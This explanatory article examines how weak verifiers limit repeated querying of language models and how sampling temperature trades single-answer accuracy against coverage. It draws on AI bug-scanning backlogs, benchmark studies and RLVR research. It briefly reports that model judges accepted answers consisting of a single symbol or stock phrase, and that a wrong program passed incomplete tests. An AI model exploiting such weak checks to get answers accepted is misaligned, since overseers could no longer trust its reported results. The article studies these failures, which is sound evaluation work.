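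Counting reports can't separate these two cases. All 25 runs used Claude models reading the same code, so their agreement shows how consistently those models interpret it. Trying an attack could separate the cases. Entering "0 OR 1=1" as the item number would delete every item on the to-do list, unless the program checks the number first. A similar attack on the other program would only print a strange line of text.

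A finding that appears only once can also be real, as the scans of the Caliptra firmware showed. Reviewers can therefore reasonably read recurring findings first, but a single appearance is a poor reason to discard a report. Lowering the temperature to get fewer one-off reports also risks missing real findings.

### Stronger and weaker checks

A better approach is to check the finding itself. The most reliable verifier is a proof checker, which accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) treats it as an oracle, because any proof it accepts is correct. If the checker runs out of time on a valid proof, the user can generate more proofs until one passes. But it works only on claims written in a formal language, and a person still has to check that the formal statement means what they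 intended.

A software flaw can be confirmed with a proof of concept, an input or short program that triggers the problem in a running copy of the software. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption library is used across the internet. He said that when a report comes with a real exploit, "that's basically job done for an engineer". A failed attempt to trigger a flaw is weaker evidence, because the flaw may appear only under conditions the tester didn't recreate.

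Even a working attack doesn't show how serious a flaw is. Claude Mythos Preview rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks, as critical. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the maintainers gave it a low score of 2.3 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal password or key.

Ordinary software tests are weaker than a proof of concept because they cover only the cases someone thought of. Stroebl and colleagues looked at an exercise asking for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's answer wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained no decimals.

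People can judge questions that no test covers, such as whether the developers intended a certain behaviour, but they are slow and they disagree. An outside security firm rated one flaw in the storage software MinIO as high severity, while MinIO's developers rated it medium.

A second model is cheap and fast, but usually the least reliable of these checks. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on verifier errors, cites a model judge that produced 33.6 percent false positives (wrong answers accepted) and 16.2 percent false negatives (right answers rejected) on 500 competition mathematics problems. Other judges reject too many right answers. In another test, a specialised model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of right ones. Some judges also accept submissions that contain no answer. When researchers submitted only a single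 symbol or a stock opening phrase, Llama 3 70B accepted it 80.6 percent of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted it 6.0 percent of the time. These are old models, and newer ones may well do better.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a way of doing economic theory with AI agents, reports the same two kinds of error in proofs. The checking model produced false alarms about notation and demands for needless generality, which a person had to sort through. The greater worry, according to the paper, is a flawed step that both the proposing and checking models accept, because it would pass unnoticed.

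Asking more judges doesn't solve this if they share the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote can make matters worse. Suppose each judge accepts right answers 90 percent of the time, accepts a deceptive third of the wrong answers 80 percent of the time, and never accepts the other wrong answers. If half of all answers are right, 77 percent of those that one judge accepts will be right. A majority vote among a very large number of such judges would accept every right answer but also every deceptive one, so only 75 percent of the accepted answers would be right.

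Voting lowers the share of accepted answers that are right when it raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. In this example, acceptance of wrong answers rises by a quarter and of right ones by a ninth. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on the mathematics problems but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

### Why a weak verifier limits the gain from more queries

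With a perfect verifier, a user can keep asking until an answer passes and be sure that it is correct. Stroebl and colleagues explain that if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, the accuracy of this method has a limit that extra queries cannot raise.

Suppose a model solves a task in 10 percent of its queries, and a verifier accepts every right answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, all 100 right ones pass, and 45 of the 900 wrong ones also pass. Of the 145 accepted answers, 100 are right, or 69 percent. A user who stops at the first accepted answer therefore has at most a 69 percent chance of getting a correct one.

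Iyengar gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a correct answer within k queries. If a is the chance that a query produces a right answer that passes, and b is the chance that it produces a wrong answer that passes, then

chance of a correct final answer = a/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^k]

The first part is the ceiling, and the second is the chance that at least one answer passes. In the example, a is 0.1 and b is 0.045. The chance of a correct final answer is 26 percent with three queries and 55 percent with ten, compared with 27 and 65 percent for a perfect verifier. With 100 queries it is 69 percent, although the model is almost certain to have produced a right answer by then.

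The ceiling falls quickly as right answers become rarer. The next table uses the same verifier.

| Success probability (p) | At least one of 100 answers is right | User ends up with a right answer after up to 100 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 69% |
| 1% | 63% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2% |

Rare successes are the main reason to repeat a query, but they are also the hardest to recognise with a weak verifier. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) also derives that the expected share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on the model's ability and the verifier's error rate, not on the number of queries. If only 1 percent of the model's answers are right, a verifier can accept only about one in 900 wrong answers for 90 percent of accepted answers to be right.

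A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's. When p is 1 percent, adding a check that accepts every right answer and 10 percent of the wrong answers that passed the first check would raise the ceiling from 17 to 67 percent. If the second check accepts all the same wrong answers as the first, the ceiling stays at 17 percent.

Stroebl and colleagues measured these ceilings on short programming exercises, using each exercise's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to judge whether answers were actually correct. Answers that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, they were wrong so often that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

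They also asked how many attempts are worth making if wrong answers do damage. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, an accepted answer is worth using only if its chance of being right is above 80 percent. In an experiment with 200 answers per exercise, the best number of attempts at this ratio was five or fewer for all four models shown. The models solved the easy exercises within a few attempts, so later attempts went to harder ones, where an accepted answer was more likely to be wrong. For some models, the best number was much higher when wrong answers did little harm.

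Later work has mostly refined this result. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) observes that most studies of picking the best of several answers still assume an accurate verifier. Iyengar tested the claim about stronger and weaker models on three programming benchmarks and found that tests passed a larger share of stronger models' wrong answers than of weaker models'. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because stronger models also produce fewer wrong answers. For example, if a weak model is right 20 percent of the time and 5 percent of its wrong answers pass, 17 percent of its accepted answers are wrong. For a strong model that is right 80 percent of the time, with 20 percent of its wrong answers passing, the figure is 5 percent.

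Iyengar also shows that no fixed policy, such as always using the strongest model, is best in every setting. His method uses a small pilot with known answers to choose the number of queries and checks. It came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed policy he tried lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

The ceiling applies to users without an answer key and to anyone searching for unknown bugs, but not to an evaluator who already knows the right answers and is only testing whether a model can produce them.

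### Who checks 38,000 findings?

In the largest searches, checking possible findings now takes longer than producing them. Anthropic has used Claude Mythos Preview and other models to look for security flaws in open-source software. On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November, a public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidates and 6,376 reviews. In about a month, the models added roughly 8,500 candidates, while people reviewed only a few hundred.

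| Anthropic's open-source scanning | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (91%) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

Between these dates, the models produced about 91 candidates a day and the firms reviewed about 27. At that pace, the firms would need more than three years to review the remaining 31,590, even if the models stopped searching. For each review, one of six security firms reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers.

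A 94 percent confirmation rate is far higher than the 22 percent of o3's reports that were right in Heelan's test, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms also reviewed the apparently serious candidates first. According to Help Net Security, Echo, a software security company, warned that the reviewed candidates were probably not a random selection, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

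The models judge severity less reliably than they judge whether a flaw exists. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that reviewers checked 1,752 candidates that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 91 percent as real, but only 62 percent as high or critical. Among 27 published flaws described by Help Net Security, the model's rating differed from the final one in 14 cases and was too high in 13 of those. A team that follows the order of the model's ratings will therefore get to some less serious flaws too early.

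Maintainers who join Anthropic's OSS Scanner service now receive reports without waiting for human review, and the service rescans their projects to look for problems that earlier scans missed. Pogorelec reports that penetration testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version and judged 85 good enough to disclose, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. If that rate holds, maintainers will see few false alarms, but they have to check the reports themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says that the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

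Many projects can't separate real findings from false alarms. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (March 2026) described maintainers' inboxes filling with AI-written reports that lacked specific details and didn't identify real errors. Accurate reports also take time to handle. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reporting because a serious bug takes two weeks to fix on average. Delay is also risky, because an attacker might find the same flaw while the report waits. VulnCheck, a security company, found 18 cases in which someone had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it, so other people were evidently finding some of the same bugs.

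For a team with a backlog like this, more runs would mostly make the queue longer. The team might get more flaws fixed by using the same computing budget to build a proof of concept for each candidate and merge duplicates before a person reads them. Duplicates are a burden even for a well-funded programme. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reported findings after discovering that many duplicated others it had already found.

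## What is lost and gained by lowering the temperature?

On models that still accept the setting, lowering the temperature is another way to get a shorter and steadier list of findings. The model gives its most likely answers more often, so one-off mistakes become rarer. Correct answers that it reaches only occasionally also become rarer, sometimes by a large factor.

The three-token vocabulary with scores of 2, 1 and 0 can illustrate both effects. Suppose the model succeeds at task A only if it draws the top token at three separate points in its answer. At T = 1, the top token has a 67 percent chance at each point, so the model succeeds on 29 percent of queries. At T = 0.5, the chance at each point is 87 percent, and the model succeeds on 65 percent of queries.

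Task B needs the second token at all three points, as a proof might if the usual approach fails. A query succeeds 1.5 percent of the time at T = 1 and 0.16 percent of the time at T = 0.5. The first success takes 68 queries on average at T = 1 and about 620 at T = 0.5.

| Temperature | Task A, one query | Task A, 100 queries | Task B, one query | Task B, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
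| 0.5 | 65% | over 99.9% | 0.16% | 15% |
| 1 | 29% | over 99.9% | 1.5% | 77% |

On a benchmark of these two tasks, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise pass@1 from 15 to 33 percent but cut expected coverage after 100 queries from 89 to 57 percent. An evaluator who looked only at pass@1 would see a clear improvement and miss the drop in coverage.

Very high temperatures cause a different problem. A real vocabulary might contain 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense at any given point in the text. Suppose we add that many nonsense tokens to the example, each with a score of −15. Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 2 increases their combined probability from 0.3 to 91 percent and reduces the second token's probability from 24 to 3 percent, so task B becomes much harder again.

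### How success changes with temperature

The most detailed measurements come from Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* They tested four open models, with 0.6 billion to about 20 billion parameters, on three benchmarks: LiveCodeBench (programming problems), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and Hi-ToM (multiple-choice questions about what characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs). For each question, they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. The experiments took about 14,000 GPU-hours.

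Orly and colleagues plotted each question's success probability against temperature and found two basic shapes. If the greedy answer is right, the curve starts at 100 percent and falls as the temperature rises. If the greedy answer is wrong, it starts at 0 percent, rises to a single peak and then falls. Apart from the small rounding effects described earlier, a model at temperature zero therefore always or never solves a given question, so repeating the query adds nothing. Some questions in the second group peak at a temperature just above zero, because a little randomness is enough to move the model off its wrong greedy answer.

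The software that fitted these curves allowed only one peak, so the curves aren't independent evidence of a single peak. But Orly and colleagues report that few questions departed from the pattern, and that most of those departures could have been due to chance.

Their results for Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench show how much a low temperature can hide.

| Temperature | 1 query | 16 queries | 512 queries |
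|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.5% | 67.4% | 75.4% |
| 1.0 | 57.3% | 79.8% | 95.5% |
| 2.0 | 50.1% | 76.1% | 91.3% |
| 3.0 | 11.3% | 49.4% | 69.1% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised coverage by about one percentage point with a single query per question, but reduced it by 20 points, or about 130 of the 646 questions compared, with 512 queries. T = 1 was already ahead with two queries per question, and with eight it covered as many questions as T = 0.1 did with 512. The percentages exclude questions that the model solved less than once in a thousand tries at every temperature, so they overstate its coverage of the full benchmark.

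A low temperature isn't always best even for a single query. GPT-OSS 20B solved 40.8 percent of its LiveCodeBench questions per query at T = 0.9 and 34.4 percent at T = 0.1.

### Why the number of queries matters

To explain which temperature works best, Orly and colleagues define a question's hardness as

H = −1 / ln(1 − p)

A question's hardness is the number of queries that gives about a 63 percent chance (exactly 1 − 1/e) of at least one success. If p, the chance that a single query succeeds, is 8 percent, the hardness is 12. If p is 1 percent, the hardness is about 100. Since p changes with temperature, a question's overall hardness is its hardness at the best temperature for that question.

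Suppose an evaluator makes 100 queries per question, and a better temperature doubles p on every question. If p rises from 10 to 20 percent, the model would almost certainly have solved the question anyway. If p rises from 0.01 to 0.02 percent, the chance of solving the question rises only from 1 to 2 percent. But if p rises from 1 to 2 percent, that chance rises from 63 to 87 percent. The best temperature therefore depends mostly on the questions whose hardness is close to the number of queries.

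The mathematics is short. The chance of solving a question within k queries is 1 − e^(−k/H), so a small increase in k adds to it at a rate of

(1/H) × e^(−k/H)

For a fixed number of queries k, the gain is largest when the hardness H equals k. Orly and colleagues call this the Goldilocks effect, and they calculate that the gain stays above about a third of its maximum over a roughly 20-fold range of hardness. With 100 queries, this range covers questions with p between about 0.16 and 3 percent.

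As the number of queries grows, the questions that matter become harder. Apart from the easy questions that do best at temperatures near zero, harder questions usually had higher best temperatures in these experiments. The trend was slight on LiveCodeBench and reversed for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the best single temperature was higher with 1,024 queries than with a single query, and in the other two it was the same.

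| Best temperature with 1 query → with 1,024 | LiveCodeBench | MATH-500 | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 1.2 | 1.1 → 1.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.3 → 1.0 | 0.2 → 0.7 | 1.4 → 1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 → 1.3 | 0.9 → 1.0 | 2.5 → 3.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7 → 0.7 | 0.2 → 1.0 | 1.1 → 1.6 |

No single temperature suits every model and task. The very high temperatures for Hi-ToM may also partly reflect guessing. Its questions have 15 options, and Orly and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly less than 30 percent of the time in a first test. When the model is confidently wrong, choosing at random would do better, and 44 random choices would have a 95 percent chance of including the right answer.

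### One temperature or several?

Dividing the queries among several temperatures might help if different questions have different best temperatures, but each question would then get fewer queries at the temperature that suits it.

Suppose two questions each have a p of 2 percent at their own best temperature and nearly zero at the other's. Splitting 100 queries equally gives each question 50 queries at its best temperature and a 64 percent chance of success. If p is 1.2 percent for both questions at some temperature in between, running all 100 queries there gives each a 70 percent chance. If p is only 0.8 percent there, the chance is 55 percent and splitting is better. When p is small, splitting is better only if p at the best temperatures is more than about twice p at the temperature in between.

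In the experiments, questions of similar difficulty usually had enough good temperatures in common for a single compromise temperature to work well. In a typical case, Mistral 7B on LiveCodeBench with 256 queries per question, the best single temperature gave 82.2 percent coverage and the best mixture gave 82.1 percent. Orly and colleagues chose both without using the question being scored. The temperature that was best for a single query, 0.3, gave only 60.8 percent coverage at 256 queries. Adjusting one temperature to the number of queries therefore captured essentially all the benefit of mixing.

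An evaluator who lacks the resources to tune the temperature could spread the queries evenly over a wide range. This gave 75.9 percent coverage in the same test, which is worse than the tuned setting but far better than staying at 0.3.

Tuning the temperature also doesn't require a perfectly representative set of questions. Orly and colleagues randomly changed the weight of each question, chose a temperature for the distorted set and scored that temperature on the original set. Even with strong distortions, about 90 percent of the choices lowered the score by less than a tenth. The choice was less reliable with only a few queries per question.

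These models are small by current standards, and the researchers turned off the two Qwen models' reasoning mode on MATH-500 and Hi-ToM. They also graded every answer automatically and counted a question as solved if any answer was correct, which is the ideal case for high temperatures. The same pattern may not hold for frontier models that reason at length or for agents that take hundreds of steps.

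### Earlier results on code and mathematics

Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that the best temperature depended on the number of queries. A Codex model with 679 million parameters did best at T = 0.2 for pass@1 and at T = 0.8 for pass@100. They explained that higher temperatures give more varied answers, which pass@k rewards. They also used top-p with a threshold of 0.95, which limited the damage a high temperature could do.

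*Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022) similarly recommends that Codex be run at a temperature of 0 to 0.2 for one answer and 0.6 to 1.0 for ten or 100. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) reports an exception, in which T = 0.8 lowered pass@100 for a model with 2.7 billion parameters, perhaps because its answers became too varied to be correct.

The same trade-off appears in diffusion models, which fill in an answer's tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025), LLaDA-8B-Instruct scored 45.7 percent on HumanEval for both pass@1 and pass@5 at the lowest temperature, so the four extra answers solved no more problems. At a higher temperature, pass@5 rose to 59.6 percent while pass@1 fell to 40.2 percent. At still higher temperatures, both fell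 sharply.

Other researchers have studied how much less accurate a single answer tends to be at a higher temperature. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the score from greedy decoding with the average score of many answers sampled at T = 1. On HumanEval, Llama 3 8B scored 58.5 percent with greedy decoding and 31.8 percent with sampling. GPT-4 Turbo lost much less, falling from 89.6 to 84.1 percent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two models lost only 3.2 and 0.7 points.

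Song and colleagues also warn that high temperatures significantly harm reasoning and code. They base this mainly on a test of Llama 3 8B at T = 1.5, in which the model did poorly on GSM8K and HumanEval but still did fairly well on open-ended requests. At temperatures between 0 and 1, they found little effect on multiple-choice questions, in line with earlier work.

These results describe the average single answer, so they don't contradict the finding that variety helps when a query is repeated many times. Song and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Llama 2 7B solved 97.7 percent of GSM8K problems when the best of 256 randomly sampled answers counted.

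The setting can also change which model scores higher. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, Qwen2-7B beat Llama 3 8B by 23.7 to 23.5 with greedy decoding but lost by 16.1 to 18.4 with sampling.

### When the average hardly changes

Several studies have found that temperature makes almost no difference. For *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (August 2026) tested models on 1,094 obscure factual questions for which reliable sources give different answers. Mother Teresa's date of birth, for example, appears as both 26 and 27 August 1910. A model had "complete recall" if it gave every documented answer and no wrong one.

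To check whether their conclusions depended on temperature, Pan and colleagues ran four models at T = 0 and T = 1. Complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. This supports their use of the benchmark to compare models' average performance, but it doesn't show whether the models could reach the same answers at both temperatures.

A model's average score can stay the same even if the model can produce far fewer different answers. Suppose lowering the temperature to zero turns the first of the two imaginary models described earlier, which solves every task half the time, into the second, which always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. The average stays at 50 percent, but coverage after ten queries per task falls from nearly 100 percent to 50 percent. Qwen3-8B's results on LiveCodeBench are a less extreme example.

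Pan and colleagues' comparison couldn't have detected a change like this, because it used one answer per question at each temperature. Gemma 4 31B had complete recall on 129 questions at T = 1 and 124 at T = 0. The researchers used McNemar's test, which compares the number of questions that changed in each direction, and every p-value was at least 0.53. With a net difference of only five questions, a p-value that high requires at least about 40 questions to have changed, for example 23 lost and 18 gained. Ordinary randomness at T = 1 could produce such changes, so single answers aren't enough to determine whether any of those questions had become unreachable at T = 0.

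The scoring would also miss the benefit of combining repeated answers. If a model gives 26 August in some answers and 27 August in others, no single answer has complete recall, but someone who read several would learn both dates. To test this, researchers would need to draw several answers per question at each temperature and count the distinct correct dates.

*PentestEval* (2025) has the same limitation in a security setting. It divides a simulated attack into stages, such as choosing a target and writing the attack code, and reports each stage's average score at temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0. No average changed by more than 0.03, and the paper concludes that tuning the temperature brings negligible benefits. That may be true for one attempt, but average scores don't show whether tuning would help someone who makes 50 attempts.

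### Reasons to lower it

Measuring the effect of a small change takes fewer samples at a low temperature. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested whether slight edits to a prompt made a model write less secure code. The researchers could compare one program from each prompt at T = 0, but they needed ten from each at T = 0.8, because a difference between two programs might have been chance. The overall finding, that some small edits changed the security of the code, was the same at both temperatures.

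Lowering the temperature does less to make an agent repeatable than replacing its random decisions with fixed rules. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes two customers of an automated security tool who scanned unchanged code again and got different numbers of findings. If an agent makes 50 random decisions and each has a 90 percent chance of repeating, two scans match at every step 0.5 percent of the time. Raising that chance to 95 percent, perhaps with a lower temperature, increases the figure to 8 percent. Replacing 40 of the decisions with fixed rules, and leaving the other 10 at 90 percent, increases it to 35 percent. The paper still recommends a lower temperature for planning and choosing tools, where the same evidence should lead to the same choice.

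Strict formats are another good reason to lower the temperature. A single misplaced bracket can make a data file unreadable. Suppose a file has 200 tokens, and at each one the model has a 0.5 percent chance of choosing the only wrong alternative at T = 1. Only 37 percent of files would be valid. Halving the temperature squares the odds between two options, so 99.5 percent of files would be valid at T = 0.5.

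Many users want one answer and have no way to check several. The best temperature for them is the one with the highest pass@1. That is often a low temperature, but GPT-OSS 20B's programming results show that it's worth testing whether it is.

### Consistent answers can be wrong

Some applications need consistency for its own sake. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, give the example of a customer-service chatbot. In many countries, a company whose chatbot gives customers different answers to the same question could face claims of deception or discrimination. Doctors would also distrust a system that gave contradictory readings of the same X-ray.

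But a consistent answer isn't necessarily correct. Pinhanez and colleagues asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at each of three temperatures. They called an answer consistent if the model gave it at least nine times.

| Model | Temperature | Consistently right | Consistently wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 43% | 7% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 58% | 22% | 64.5% |
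| DeepSeek 7B | 1.0 | 24% | 10% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.3 | 41% | 33% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 1.0 | 77% | 10% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 0.3 | 81% | 15% | 82.6% |

Lowering the temperature raised the share of questions that Llama answered consistently from 50 to 79 percent, but its accuracy rose by only 3 points. The share of questions that it consistently got wrong tripled. The larger models were more consistent at every temperature, so lowering it could help or hurt them less.

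A low temperature also makes agreement between answers less informative to a user who repeats a question to see whether the model is sure. When Llama was consistent at T = 1, it was right 86 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent at T = 0.3. But fewer questions get a consistent answer at the higher temperature.

*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) looks for mistakes by having a model write several programs for one task and running them on the same inputs. If their outputs differ, at least one program must be wrong. With two programs per task, this method had a detection rate of 33 to 40 percent, and the rate rose with the number of programs and the temperature. At T = 0 on a perfectly repeatable system, all the programs would be identical, so the method would never find an error.

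### Temperature in searches for bugs

In a bug search, lowering the temperature can reduce both false alarms and real findings. In the previous section's example, the model reported a real bug in 8 percent of runs, reported each of 200 harmless places in 1 percent of runs, and made one mistake in 90 percent of runs. Suppose these figures are for T = 1 and each report depends on a single choice between reporting and not reporting. Halving the temperature then squares the odds, so the rate falls to about 0.75 percent for the real bug and 0.01 percent for each harmless place, but rises to about 99 percent for the mistake.

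| Temperature and number of runs | Chance of finding the real bug | Scattered false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1, 20 runs | 81% | 36 |
| T = 0.5, 20 runs | 14% | less than 1 |
| T = 0.5, 221 runs | 81% | 4 or 5 |

With the same number of runs, the lower temperature nearly eliminates the scattered false alarms but usually misses the bug. It needs eleven times as many runs to find the bug as often as the higher temperature does, but it still leaves far fewer false alarms to check. This could be worthwhile if runs are easy to add and a reader's time is scarce. However, it works only because the bug was more likely than any of the scattered false alarms at the original temperature. If the bug had been less likely than they were, lowering the temperature would have made the list worse. Lowering the temperature also makes the persistent mistake almost certain.

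Few studies have tested this directly in practice. *Harnessing the Power of LLM to Support Binary Taint Analysis* (2023) used GPT-4 to check whether untrusted input could reach dangerous parts of a program. Across 11 temperatures, the results varied less below 0.4. At T = 0.5, all five rounds agreed on an average of 80 percent of the real flaws, but on only 58 percent for one type of flaw. A single round could therefore miss flaws that another would find, even at a moderate temperature.

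*NATLM* (2025), which looks for flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), comes closest to testing temperature together with repetition. T = 0.7 gave the best results as the number of reports per contract grew, consistent with the findings from code benchmarks. *Checkstyle+* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a much easier task, which was to look for 56 violations of style rules in ten Java files. At least 99.5 percent of its reports were correct at every setting tested, so more variety didn't lead to more false alarms. However, style rules leave much less room for misinterpretation than security flaws do.

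In one test of bug repair, the effect of temperature depended on the bug. *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025) had GPT-4 repeatedly try to fix small faulty programs at three temperatures. GPT-4 fixed some reliably at every temperature and almost never fixed others. Its success rate on several more fell sharply as the temperature rose, but it fixed two programs most often at the middle setting, as we'd expect if different problems have different best temperatures.

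Researchers often choose a low temperature in advance instead of testing several. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2023) measured how often ten answers agreed at temperatures of 0 and 0.2, and preferred 0 because it was more consistent. *Representation Matters* (2026) used a temperature of 0.2 and one query per case, leaving repeated runs for future work. These choices make it easier to compare prompts or ways of presenting code, but they can't reveal vulnerabilities that a model recognises only occasionally.

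The evidence that a low temperature hides rare findings comes mainly from mathematics and programming benchmarks, where a computer can check thousands of answers. It probably applies to bug searches too, because the model draws its tokens in the same way, but the size of the loss is unknown. To measure it, someone would have to scan the same program repeatedly at several temperatures and confirm every distinct finding.

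## What else makes repeated queries find different things?

Temperature changes how often a model gives each possible answer, but it does little for an answer that the model's training and prompt have made almost impossible. Suppose a model recognises a bug only if it draws one particular token, whose score is 12 below that of the top token, and the vocabulary also contains 100,000 nonsense tokens that score 15 below the top. At T = 1, the useful token has about a six in a million chance. Raising the temperature helps at first, but the nonsense tokens soon take up most of the probability, and no temperature raises the useful token's chance above about one in 16,000. A new prompt that raised the token's score by 10 would give it a 12 percent chance at T = 1.

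Runs of the same prompt share the same training, instructions and division of the work, and any of these can cause all the runs to miss something. If a model has learned to treat a certain kind of input filter as safe, it may dismiss the same flaw in every run. A prompt that asks for memory errors makes every run less likely to find permission checks that are missing. If the harness shows the model one file at a time, no run will find a flaw that arises only when two files interact.

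### How alike are a model's answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much models repeat themselves on requests that have many good answers. They took 100 such requests from real chatbot conversations and drew 50 answers to each from every model, at T = 1 with a top-p threshold of 0.9. They compared the answers using software that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scores how close two lists are. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. For 79 percent of the pairings of a model with a request, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8.

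Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models gave the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues then doubled the temperature to 2 and added min-p, a filter that removes tokens much less likely than the most likely one, but 61 percent of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

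Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two answers to one request share a topic and usually a length and style, even if their ideas differ. They used answers from 43 of the original models to measure how similar answers with different ideas are. Pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

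They also had a model label what each of 2,150 metaphors compared time to. A river appeared in 90 percent of the answers, and the next most common comparison, a thief, in 4.5 percent. There were 144 different comparisons, although nearly half of them came from only one model, which answered with long lists. More queries can produce these rarer comparisons. Nobody knows whether people would choose the river less often, because neither group has a reliable set of human answers for comparison.

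These similarity scores are a poor guide to bug searches, where two reports can share nearly all their wording but differ on the one line that matters. Repetition is also less of a problem in bug searches if the repeated answer is right.

### How training can narrow the range

Some of the repetition may come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the training on checkable answers that Dragoi and colleagues studied. The model attempts each problem several times, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. This raises the average success rate, but it can also concentrate the model on the approaches that already work best.

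*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this training helps least on the hardest problems. GRPO, a widely used form of it, compares each attempt with the average of its group. If every attempt fails, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, all eight attempts in a group fail 92 percent of the time. The training therefore seldom reinforces a rare solution, and changes that help on other problems can make it even rarer.

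In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original "base" models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percent at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

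An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 5 percent of attempts. Training raises the success probability to 50 percent on 60 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 30 on average and the base model solves 5. With ten attempts, the trained model leads by 60 to 40. By the 18th attempt, the base model has solved more problems than the trained model, and by the 100th it has solved about 99 while the trained model has solved 60.

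When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, it regained only a little of the lost coverage. They also checked whether the base models were just guessing the right answers. For 25 of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, one base model answered correctly at least once but in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. The researchers read the reasoning behind those correct answers and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems. This is good evidence against the guessing objection that Dragoi and colleagues raised, at least for these problems.

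Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but does not add new ones. Several later studies suggest that this conclusion is too general.

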